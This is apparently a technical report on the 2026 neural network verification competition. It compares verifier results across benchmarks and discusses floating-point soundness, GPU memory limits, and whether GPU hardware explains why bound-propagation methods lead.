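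The table shows how many instances each tool solved on 11 benchmarks from the regular track. SuperSimple and nnenum ran on the CPU machine, and the other four tools ran on the GPU machine. A dash means the tool solved nothing or did not enter.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | SuperSimple | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 92 | 183 |
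| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 963 | 823 | 841 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 180 | 152 | 152 | 150 | 151 | 147 | 22 |
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 150 | 148 | 146 | 149 | 149 | 87 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 | 33 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 | 35 | – |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 | 11 | – |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | – | – | – |
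| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 | – | – |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 | – | – |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 | – | – | – |

The leading tools now tie on several benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT all solved every ACAS Xu instance, and nine tools solved all 60 instances of LinearizeNN. The results differ much more where a proof needs a long search. On the quadrotor benchmark, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties, while no other tool proved any, although most of them also had a GPU.

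The Challenging Certified Training benchmark contains image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. He then chose ten properties per network, including three that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. The reigning champion, α,β-CROWN, had therefore already failed to solve 18 of the 60 instances. In the competition, it solved 38, more than any other tool.

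The winner, α,β-CROWN, also improved between 2024 and 2026 while running on the same type of GPU machine, so the hardware cannot explain its gains. It solved 84 of the 200 vision-transformer instances in 2024 and 123 in 2026. On CIFAR-100, it went from 149 to 160 out of 200, although its developers selected the images at random and may not have used the same ones in both years.

α,β-CROWN lost 56 of the possible 2,400 points, and 38.5 of them were on the vision transformers. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that finished tenth, declared all 200 of those properties true. No other tool produced a counterexample to any of these answers. But the benchmark's designers had removed most of the images for which attacks succeeded, so it provides little opportunity to catch a mistake. ACT solved only 49 instances on CIFAR-100. Excluding its vision-transformer result would raise α,β-CROWN's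 lead over Vibecheck slightly, from 65 points to 69.

NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth partly because of wrong answers. Without the penalties, it would have scored about 1,866 points and finished ahead of PyRAT.

Two new tools further down the ranking help to show how much of a verifier's performance comes from the GPU and how much from the method. Bright, from the University of Kent, implements DeepPoly, α-CROWN and β-CROWN in JAX, a Python library for GPU computation. It supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and entered 11 benchmarks, but it averaged 91% on them and solved the fifth-highest number of instances. Bright is still under development, but its developers got good results from published methods.

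Agate, an early version of a verifier by David Shriver, also runs on the GPU and splits the input set, but it uses interval bounds. It proved 85 of the 139 true properties on ACAS Xu, while nnenum proved all 139 on a CPU machine. A bug in how Agate wrote its counterexamples put it in last place with a score of 0, but the bug does not explain the missing proofs. Its loose bounds were a handicap even on small networks that a GPU can process quickly.

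### Vibecheck

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and has a model write most of the code. Both were on the team that entered nnenum, and Bak is one of the competition's organisers, so Vibecheck had experienced supervisors.

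It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, a MIP solver and optimised slopes, as in α-CROWN. It handles the splits with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new".

Vibecheck matched α,β-CROWN's score on 13 of the 24 benchmarks and beat it on two. It proved 1,947 properties, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982, and found 1,161 counterexamples, compared with 1,182. One benchmark accounts for 39 points of the 65-point gap in the overall score. It consists of traffic-sign classifiers whose layers use the sign function instead of a ReLU. No verifier proved a property on it, but α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. Because every benchmark has the same weight, those 14 extra counterexamples added far more to the gap than the 12 extra proofs α,β-CROWN found on the vision transformers, which were worth only 6 points.

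On benchmarks where the difference came from proofs, Vibecheck was usually close behind. It proved 125 properties on CIFAR-100, compared with 127, and tied at 139 on Tiny ImageNet. It was further behind on Challenging Certified Training, with 22 proofs compared with 27, and on NN4Sys, with 184 compared with 194.

Vibecheck's developers, like the other teams, could adjust their tool to benchmarks that had been public for years. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning of tools among their aims for future competitions. Vibecheck also did well on some newer benchmarks, solving all 120 instances of one whose designers had altered its networks to contain more unstable neurons. Its weakest result in the extended track was on a new set of properties derived from ACAS Xu, where it solved 38 of 50 instances and α,β-CROWN solved all 50.

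Vibecheck weakens the idea that α,β-CROWN leads because years of engineering have made it hard to copy. By 2026, the main methods and several implementations were public, and two people with a coding model came within 3% of its score in two months. The same two developers were involved in both Vibecheck, which came second, and nnenum, which came eleventh. The gap between the two tools does not measure what the GPU contributed, because Vibecheck also has more methods and nobody entered a version of it on the CPU machine.

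### SuperSimple

Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a deliberately basic verifier to find out how much of the competition needs advanced methods. The verifier first searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly moves an input in the direction that most increases the violation and returns it to the permitted set. If the attack fails, SuperSimple computes CROWN bounds, and if these are too loose, it tunes the slopes with α-CROWN. If the property is still unproved, it returns "unknown". It uses the auto_LiRPA library for the bounds and never splits a problem into subproblems.

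SuperSimple can run on a GPU, but Kaulen entered it on the CPU machine. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances, or 46%, and came ninth with 665.3 points. ACT, in tenth place, solved seven more instances but scored 15 points less.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. On SafeNLP, it found all 662 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found, which make up more than two-fifths of the instances SuperSimple solved. A simple attack on a CPU is therefore enough to falsify most of the false properties in the competition, but proving most of the true ones takes more than SuperSimple's methods.

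The proofs it did find were concentrated in a few benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 21 | 25 |
| Distribution shifts in digit images | 53 | 64 |
| SafeNLP | 161 | 418 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| NN4Sys | 26 | 194 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0 | 139 |

On the malware classifiers, bound propagation without branching proved all but one of the properties that the winner proved. Such a benchmark barely tests a verifier's search, and finding such cases was one of Kaulen's reasons for entering SuperSimple. On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple proved fewer than half of the true properties, even though the networks are tiny, because splitting the input set matters more there than the size of the matrix products.

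The zeros on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet arose partly because the designers had removed the images that CROWN with fixed slopes could prove robust. Of the remaining images, SuperSimple could at best prove those for which tuning the slopes was enough, and it had to do so on CPUs within 100 seconds. The competition did not include a run on the GPU machine, which would have shown how many of the missing proofs needed a faster processor and how many needed branching.

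GPUs do not explain why SuperSimple ranked above nnenum, since both tools ran on the same type of machine. nnenum proved 683 properties, 139 more than SuperSimple, and solved twice as many ACAS Xu instances. SuperSimple finished ahead because it found 312 more counterexamples, lost fewer points to penalties and, though a short program, supported more kinds of network through auto_LiRPA. Its attack supplied most of the points.

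## Rounding errors, memory and network size: the limits of GPU bound propagation

The theorems behind bound propagation assume exact real numbers, but GPU verifiers usually use 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every operation. A "proved" result can therefore be wrong even if the method is mathematically sound and the program has no bugs.

### How rounding can produce a false proof

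Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, and the last layer of a network computes

f(x) = −16,777,216 − x + 16,777,216 + 0.5

where the two large terms come from neurons that are constant over the input set. These terms cancel, so f(x) = 0.5 − x, which falls to −0.5 at x = 1. The property f > 0 is false.

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision. Just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, the format can represent only even whole numbers. A verifier that adds the terms from left to right at x = 1 must first round −16,777,217 to −16,777,216. Adding the second large term gives 0, and adding the last term gives 0.5. This lower bound is positive, so the verifier reports the property as proved. If it had added the two large terms first, the bound would have been −0.5.

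Terms this large are rare in trained networks. A single operation normally introduces a relative error of at most 6 parts in 100 million, but a backward pass sums thousands of products for each coefficient at every layer. The accumulated error matters when a bound is very close to zero. Branch and bound makes such cases more likely because it closes a subproblem as soon as its bound is positive, however small the margin.

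Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up solves this problem. In the example, the first sum then becomes −16,777,218 and the final bound is −1.5, which is looser than the true minimum but valid. GPUPoly stores every coefficient as a small interval, which gives the same protection.

Sound rounding makes GPU computation much slower. The slowdown reported in 2021 was up to 64 times, compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but the factor depends on the chip. ERAN's sound double-precision arithmetic needed four times as many operations, and a V100 performs double-precision operations at half the single-precision rate, which suggests a slowdown of about eight times. Many consumer GPUs run double precision at 1/32 of the single-precision rate or less. In the β-CROWN experiments, a GPU processed 56 to 97 times as many subproblems per second as one CPU core, so a 64-fold slowdown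 would cancel most of that advantage unless the CPU version slowed down as well.

PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic on the CPU, but they make no such claim for the GPU. They moved to the GPU machine in 2026, so any analyses that PyRAT ran on the GPU that year lacked this guarantee. α,β-CROWN can use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. The 64-bit format would give the right answer in the example above, but it makes rounding errors much smaller without eliminating them.

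### The deployed network also rounds

Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic would prove a statement about an idealised network, because the program that runs the network does its own rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). SoftSign never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. It falls because the program has to round the second denominator from 16.00000286 up to 16.00000381. A proof that SoftSign never decreases, though correct for exact arithmetic, would therefore not hold for the software.

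The order of operations also affects rounding errors. Fast convolution routines group their additions differently, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. According to Manino and colleagues, these differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that neural network verifiers produce. ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, does not record enough detail to determine which order a program will use.

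One alternative is to verify the program code itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Verifying the exact arithmetic is therefore possible in principle, but for now only on networks far smaller than those GPU verifiers handle.

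### Testing whether verifiers are sound

Programming errors can also produce false proofs. If a verifier wrongly claims that a property is false, the mistake is easy to expose, because the verifier has to supply a counterexample and anyone can run the network on it. But a claim that a property is true comes with no such evidence, so the competition can penalise a false one only if another tool finds a counterexample.

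SobolBox, which came twelfth in 2026, shows how much this check can miss. It samples inputs and then searches for the highest and lowest outputs. If it finds no violation, it can declare the property true, although its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In the regular track, SobolBox received credit for declaring 204 properties true, including 115 on ACAS Xu, without proving any of them. Only two of its answers were marked incorrect, and most were probably right.

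SoundnessBench, a benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team, addresses this weakness. Some of its properties were built around known counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding. If the organisers use these known answers, a verifier that wrongly declares such a property true can lose points even when every other tool misses the counterexample. In 2026, they still relied on counterexamples submitted by the tools, but Ladner and colleagues plan to use the known answers. The 2026 version had 60 instances on two networks.

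| Tool | Declared true, accepted | Counterexamples found | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

The results are fairly reassuring for bound propagation. Five tools with different methods each had 14 proofs accepted. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found most of the hidden counterexamples, while SuperSimple's standard attack found none. α,β-CROWN lost first place on this benchmark because of a single mistake, which was its only incorrect result in the regular track.

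Across that track, eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. These counts are a poor measure of unsoundness because they include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's total is mostly due to the bug in how it wrote counterexamples. Most of the incorrect results from NeuralSAT and nnenum were on one benchmark, SafeNLP. A count of zero is also weak evidence of soundness, because a tool may have produced false proofs for which nobody found a counterexample.

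Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance. For example, 1.00005 − x is positive for every x between 0 and 1, but negative at x = 1.0001. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, one tool could correctly prove that the expression stays positive between 0 and 1 while another received credit for refuting it.

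Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the original constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on this input on a CPU, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and tools that declared the property true lose points. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but the other tools do not lose any.

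Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. On a cruise-control benchmark of 50 instances in the extended track, α,β-CROWN received credit for proving 34, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for refuting 17, and none was penalised. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property must have counted as both true and false. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is itself a rounded computation, so no rule of this kind can settle every borderline case.

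### Proofs that a separate program can check

A more reliable solution is to require evidence for "proved" answers too. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer argue in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that bugs are inevitable in verifiers with more than 20,000 lines of code, and they cite several reports of verifiers that declared false properties true. If a verifier output its proof, a much smaller program could check it, and users would only have to trust the checker.

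A bound propagation verifier could record its finished search so that a separate program can check it. The record would list the splits and, for every closed subproblem, the slopes and multipliers that made its bound positive. The GPU finds these values with rounded calculations, but they would still be usable because every permitted choice of slopes and multipliers gives a valid bound. The checker would confirm that the splits cover every case and then recompute each bound once with sound rounding, without repeating the gradient steps.

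The number of subproblems is the main difficulty. On the small Base network, β-CROWN explored an average of 208,000 per property. The checker would also have to verify the bounds on the hidden neurons and any cutting planes, including those from a commercial solver. A bound that was only just positive in 32-bit arithmetic might fail the check, and the search would then have to continue. The competition does not yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

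### What fills the GPU's memory

A GPU verifier has to hold the network's weights, the coefficients of the backward pass and the tuned slopes in memory. If two neighbouring layers have 10,000 neurons each, the backward pass needs 10,000 rows of 10,000 coefficients to bound every neuron in the second layer. At four bytes per coefficient, that takes 400 MB for the lower bounds and another 400 MB for the upper bounds. Each subproblem has its own relaxation and so needs its own coefficients, which means a batch of 30 subproblems would fill the 24 GB of the competition's A10G.

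Bounding only the output takes much less memory. Each subproblem then needs a single row of 10,000 coefficients, or 40 kB, so a thousand subproblems need 40 MB. The β-CROWN search therefore saves memory as well as time by computing most hidden bounds once at the root and reusing them.

Tuning the slopes brings back the larger memory requirement. If each neuron in the second layer has its own slopes for the first layer, there are up to 100 million slopes, and gradient ascent needs a gradient for each. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, found that these slopes, rather than the weights, were the memory bottleneck when α,β-CROWN ran branch and bound.

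Researchers have tried to relieve the memory bottleneck by adapting two techniques for training large models on several GPUs. One of them, tensor parallelism, splits both the weights and the backward coefficients across GPUs. Its first test used a network with 4,096 input neurons and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose main weight matrix takes up about 4 GB. Running CROWN on a batch of 2,048 inputs needed 26,826 MB on one GPU, and the weights accounted for less than a sixth of that. Storing one number per hidden neuron for each input in the batch takes another 2.1 GB, and a backward pass needs several arrays of this size. With two GPUs, the peak fell to 13,513 MB on each, just over half.

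Under this scheme, the bounds become less accurate as networks get deeper. CROWN needs bounds on the hidden neurons inside the split layers, and computing them exactly would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds instead. On digit classifiers from the 2022 competition, their lower bounds matched the originals almost exactly for the shallowest network, but were off by up to 5.6 for a deeper one and by up to 792 for the deepest. The bounds remained sound, but an error of that size makes them useless for most proofs.

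The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the weights. Each GPU stores a share of every weight matrix, and the GPUs assemble a layer's full matrix just before using it and delete it afterwards. The arithmetic does not change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Using two GPUs reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide, fully connected networks.

A simple formula shows why this technique has a limit. Suppose a network has d layers of h neurons, and the backward pass keeps C coefficient matrices in memory at once. The amount of numbers stored on each GPU is roughly

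one GPU: (d + C)h²
P GPUs: (d/P + 1 + C)h²

Adding GPUs shrinks only the first term. With d = 4 and C = 4, even an unlimited number of GPUs would reduce the requirement only from 8h² to 5h². The measured savings with two GPUs exceeded the formula's prediction, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute to overheads it omits. They also used the technique to complete a proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks in the competition. α,β-CROWN already handles that network on a single GPU, so the proof shows that the technique works with branch and bound but does not extend the size of network that verifiers can handle.

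### The largest networks verified

The number of parameters alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The table compares six benchmarks from the 2026 competition. The third column gives the number of input values that can vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
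| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The networks with tens of millions of parameters mostly have very few varying inputs. VGGNet16 takes whole images as input, but many of its properties change only a few pixels. Its first layer has 3.2 million neurons, so a full matrix of coefficients between two layers of that size would take up about 41 TB. If only one input value varies, a verifier can instead pass linear bounds forwards from the input with one coefficient per neuron, which takes 13 MB for each set of bounds at that layer. Convolutional structure also reduces the memory needed for the harder properties. The resulting proofs are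 valid for the full 138-million-parameter network, but many of them cover only a very small set of inputs.

The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet their success rate is the lowest in the table. A transformer's attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input and then apply the softmax function, so the verifier has to relax many operations besides ReLUs. The benchmark's designers had already simplified the networks to make verification feasible, using only two or three layers with three attention heads each, and batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. Each property allows every pixel value to change by at most 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The networks classify only about 60% of unperturbed images correctly.

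Verification can also take too long on moderately sized networks trained to be easier to verify. The next table breaks down the α,β-CROWN runs from which Kaulen built the Challenging Certified Training benchmark. The runs covered 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the timeouts to the proofs to give the highest possible share of robust images.

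| Network and perturbation | Correct without perturbation | Proved robust | Timed out | Proved or timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
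| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The 2,994 timeouts used about 832 hours of computing time. The overall timeout rate was only 5%, but timeouts can change which network looks better. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller perturbation, more images were proved robust for the standard network than for the wide one. The wide network could still be the more robust of the two, because it has more than twice as many undecided images. It certainly is if it is robust on more than about 86% of them. Researchers who use proved robustness to choose between training methods could therefore reject a better network because it is harder to verify.

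### Language models

Large language models now in use have hundreds of billions of parameters, and some have about a trillion. A trillion is more than 7,000 times the number in VGGNet16 and more than ten million times the number in the competition's vision transformers. Large language models are also transformers, the type of network on which verifiers do worst relative to network size.

SafeNLP, the competition's sentence-classification benchmark, avoids this problem by verifying only the small classifier at the end of the system. Sentence-BERT, a language model, first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, then uses them to predict, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks the classifier over a 30-dimensional box drawn around several versions of a sentence. The proof does not guarantee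 that Sentence-BERT will map a new paraphrase into that box.

NeuralSAT's developers have proposed ZonoGPT (2026), a way of representing sets of values, as a step towards verifying large GPT models. Another attempt, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), covers all of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. It checks whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input text change slightly. To limit the computation, it tracks only some of the 50,257 possible tokens in detail.

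The method approximates the model by its derivatives around one input and enlarges the resulting set by a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples at a perturbation size of 0.002, but some certificates proved wrong in tests. With a multiplier of 2, no errors appeared in the tests, but the share of samples certified fell to 40%. The tests covered 150 different samples from GPT-2 and a smaller model, BERT-tiny, each at three perturbation sizes. Finding no errors in 150 independent samples is compatible with an error rate of about 2%. Choosing the multiplier this way therefore gives statistical evidence that the certificates are correct, rather than a proof, even for a single next token.

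## Hardware, algorithms and competition rules as explanations of the change

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were badly suited to large matrix products. Deep networks became widely accepted only after researchers began training them on GPUs, which chipmakers had designed for graphics. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to classify cats, and a year later another team did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

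Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Verification offers some direct evidence, because researchers have run a few of the same programs on both kinds of processor. If GPU bound propagation won a hardware lottery, one would expect the following:

- Without a GPU, bound propagation loses its lead over methods based on linear programming.
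- Other methods do about as well once they run on a GPU.
- A losing method catches up when suitable hardware or software appears, as deep networks did.
- The match between method and chip was luck, and not something researchers worked to create.

The word "lottery" suggests luck, but Hooker's definition does not require it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) uses a looser definition, in which an idea succeeds "not solely due to its inherent merits" but because it fits existing machines. Almost any method that runs faster on a GPU could meet that standard, so Hooker's stricter definition is more useful here.

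### The case for hardware

CROWN and DeepPoly already ran on CPUs in 2018 and 2019. With GPUs and batching, verifiers could compute their bounds quickly enough to handle hundreds of thousands of subproblems.

Hooker's definition also covers software. In the 1980s, AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write. Developers of GPU verifiers were luckier, because PyTorch already supplied the matrix routines and gradients they needed.

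The competition's organisers give GPUs much of the credit. Bak and colleagues wrote that GPU tools generally did better in 2021. Only three of the 12 tools ran on the GPU machine that year, and they finished first, third and fourth. Brix and colleagues add that the top three teams of 2022 all chose GPU machines. They argue that GPUs made simple bound propagation more efficient and made it practical to approximately solve the linear programs used in verification.

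The 2021 ranking exaggerates the effect of the hardware, however, because the GPU tools also supported more kinds of network. They entered 8.7 of the nine benchmarks on average, compared with 4.6 for the CPU tools. One of the CPU tools could only search for counterexamples, and another entered just one benchmark. The difference between the two groups is therefore weak evidence of how a GPU would have affected any particular tool.

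### Tighter bounds

β-CROWN was still much faster than the LP-based search when it ran on a CPU, which contradicts the first expectation. This comparison excludes any advantage from the GPU but not from the software, because the CPU version also used PyTorch.

A GPU alone did not make other methods competitive. The batched search with fixed slopes and the semidefinite solver SDP-FO both ran on GPUs but were far slower than searches with tuned bounds.

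Bright and Agate, two tools in the 2026 competition, are both written in JAX and ran on the same type of GPU machine, but they compute very different bounds. The table shows how many properties each of five tools proved on the nine benchmarks that Bright and Agate both entered, based on the results published by Ladner and colleagues. It leaves out counterexamples because of the bug in how Agate wrote them.

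| Tool | Machine | Method | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | tuned linear bounds, cuts, branching | 1,021 |
| Bright | GPU | tuned linear bounds, branching | 833 |
| nnenum | CPU | zonotopes and star sets, branching | 616 |
| SuperSimple | CPU | tuned linear bounds, no branching | 429 |
| Agate | GPU | interval bounds, branching on inputs | 254 |

Two CPU tools proved more than Agate did with a GPU, and one of them never splits a problem. Agate proved less partly because it lacks features, as it can split only the input set. But it also fell behind Bright on ACAS Xu, where splitting the inputs works well, with 85 proofs to Bright's 133.

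Cuts are also part of this explanation. Brix and colleagues note that the top two tools of 2022 both added these constraints to their relaxations. They conclude that successful tools use GPUs to handle tight encodings efficiently, so they credit hardware and method together.

### Tools that changed machines

VeriNet's developers switched to a GPU machine in 2022, and the tool fell from second place to third. The GPU did not close the gap to the winner, but VeriNet might have done worse on a CPU. The two years' results are also hard to compare, because the number of scored benchmarks had grown from 8 to 12 and the competitors had changed.

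PyRAT's switch in 2026 and the gap between Vibecheck and nnenum are also hard to interpret, because both the software and the machine differed. nnenum's first place on ACAS Xu in 2021 shows only that a CPU tool could win on small networks with the help of speed bonuses.

The missing experiment is to run the leading tools on both machines with the same benchmarks and time limits. This became easier in 2026, when the organisers published their evaluation platform, which lets anyone with a suitable server run a tool on the competition's benchmarks. Running α,β-CROWN or Vibecheck on 64 virtual CPUs would provide more evidence about the role of the GPU than another year of rankings.

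### Prices and time limits

The competition compares what tools can do with about $3 an hour of rented computing. This is sensible for users who rent machines, but it makes the ranking depend on Amazon's prices. If GPUs became more expensive to rent, the organisers would have to offer CPU teams a larger machine to keep the cost equal. A comparison based on purchase price or electricity could also pair different CPU and GPU machines.

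Prices may also affect which machine a team chooses. The organisers added the GPU machine with the stronger CPU in 2022, the year VeriNet's developers switched. The better option may have influenced them, although Brix and colleagues do not give the developers' reasons.

Different relative prices would probably not have changed the winner. Doubling the number of CPU cores can at best halve search time, and one more level of splits can double the size of the search tree. α,β-CROWN also won in 2021, when GPU teams had to use a much weaker CPU.

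Time limits probably matter more. The limits for a benchmark's instances can total at most six hours, so a benchmark with 200 instances can allow an average of at most 108 seconds each. Wang and colleagues gave β-CROWN an hour per property, which was long enough for one CPU core to solve almost as many properties as a GPU, though far more slowly. A limit of 100 seconds would have cut off more of the CPU's proofs than the GPU's. Hardware speed therefore matters more under the competition's rules than it did in the original experiment.

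### Breadth, tuning and team size

Bright's 2026 result shows how strongly the scoring rewards tools that support many kinds of network. Bright finished 1,343 points behind α,β-CROWN, and 93% of that gap came from the 13 benchmarks Bright did not enter. On the other 11, Bright scored 1,000 points and α,β-CROWN scored 1,099.

Brix and colleagues value the emphasis on breadth because it encourages developers to build tools that users can apply to new problems, but they also worry that it discourages new teams. Only 11 of the 18 tools registered in 2022 took part.

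The number of benchmarks each tool entered does not explain who came first. In 2021, α,β-CROWN and VeriNet entered the same number of scored benchmarks, but α,β-CROWN averaged 97% on them and VeriNet 88%. In 2026, ranking the tools by total instances solved would have produced the same top four in the same order.

The effect of tuning is harder to assess. Many successful tools combine several methods, each with its own settings, and Brix and colleagues write that the choice of settings can change performance significantly. The rules let teams choose settings for each benchmark. α,β-CROWN's developers maintain a separate competition version, which they recommend only for reproducing the results. No published run shows how many points α,β-CROWN would lose with its default settings.

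NeuralSAT's results suggest that a tool can do well without tuning. It came second in 2024 and 2025, and its developers say that it runs on the competition's benchmarks without any tuning. Team size is not a good predictor of success. In 2021, VeriNet came second with two developers and Marabou came fifth with eight, while α,β-CROWN had nine.

### Who wrote the benchmarks

Many of the benchmarks come from the competing teams, which could give a team an advantage on problems it knows well. The 2021 results allow a simple check, since every scored benchmark except ACAS Xu, seven of the eight, came from a team with a tool in the competition.

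| Benchmark in 2021 | Proposed by the developers of | Their tool's score | α,β-CROWN's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks | α,β-CROWN | 100% | 100% |
| ReLU and sigmoid digit classifiers | ERAN | 70.1% | 100% |
| Convolutional CIFAR-10 networks | Marabou | 45.0% | 100% |
| Fully connected digit classifiers | VeriNet | 92.7% | 100% |
| Database indexing | NV.jl | 48.1% | 100% |
| Base, Wide and Deep | OVAL | 100% | 89.0% |
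| Networks with pooling | NNV | 0% | 100% |

α,β-CROWN beat the proposing team's tool on five of the six benchmarks that came from other teams. Without the residual networks, its lead over VeriNet would have shrunk only from 75 points to 63. The benchmark did affect the contest for third place. OVAL did not support residual networks, and without them it would have finished 19 points ahead of ERAN instead of 62 behind.

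By 2026, the α,β-CROWN team had more influence on the competition. It proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track: the CIFAR-100 networks, Tiny ImageNet, the vision transformers, the object detector, the quadrotor controller, SoundnessBench, and NN4Sys, which it proposed with researchers at Northeastern University. Several came from the team's own research. For example, the vision-transformer benchmark is based on the team's work on branch and bound for functions other than ReLU.

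| Tool in 2026 | Score on the team's 7 benchmarks | Score on the other 17 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 643.9 | 1,700.0 |
| Vibecheck | 646.1 | 1,632.5 |
| PyRAT | 380.6 | 1,433.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 352.9 | 1,372.6 |

α,β-CROWN had or shared the best score on all 17 benchmarks from other sources, so its victory did not depend on its own. On the seven it had proposed, Vibecheck actually scored slightly higher, because α,β-CROWN lost 17 points for a single mistake on SoundnessBench.

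Writing some of the benchmarks may have widened α,β-CROWN's lead over tools further down the ranking, though. It led PyRAT by an average of 38 points per benchmark on those its own team wrote and by 16 on the others. This could reflect an unfair advantage, but the team's benchmarks may also be harder. For the vision transformers and the two sets of image classifiers, the team removed images that CROWN or a similar method could easily prove robust, and weaker tools would have scored most easily on those images.

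The teams also have some control over one another. In 2021, they met online to agree on the benchmarks. According to the call for VNN-COMP 2026, participants vote on the proposals, and all seven of the team's benchmarks won enough votes for the regular track. But teams can vote only on proposed benchmarks, so a group that proposes many still influences which problems the field works on.

### A match that researchers worked for

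Hooker writes that machine learning researchers treat hardware as fixed and work around it. The developers of GPU verifiers also worked with existing chips, and repeatedly changed their methods to suit them. GPUPoly's dense blocks are one example. β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and Clip-and-Verify likewise rewrite work that would otherwise need an LP solver as operations that a GPU can run in batches.

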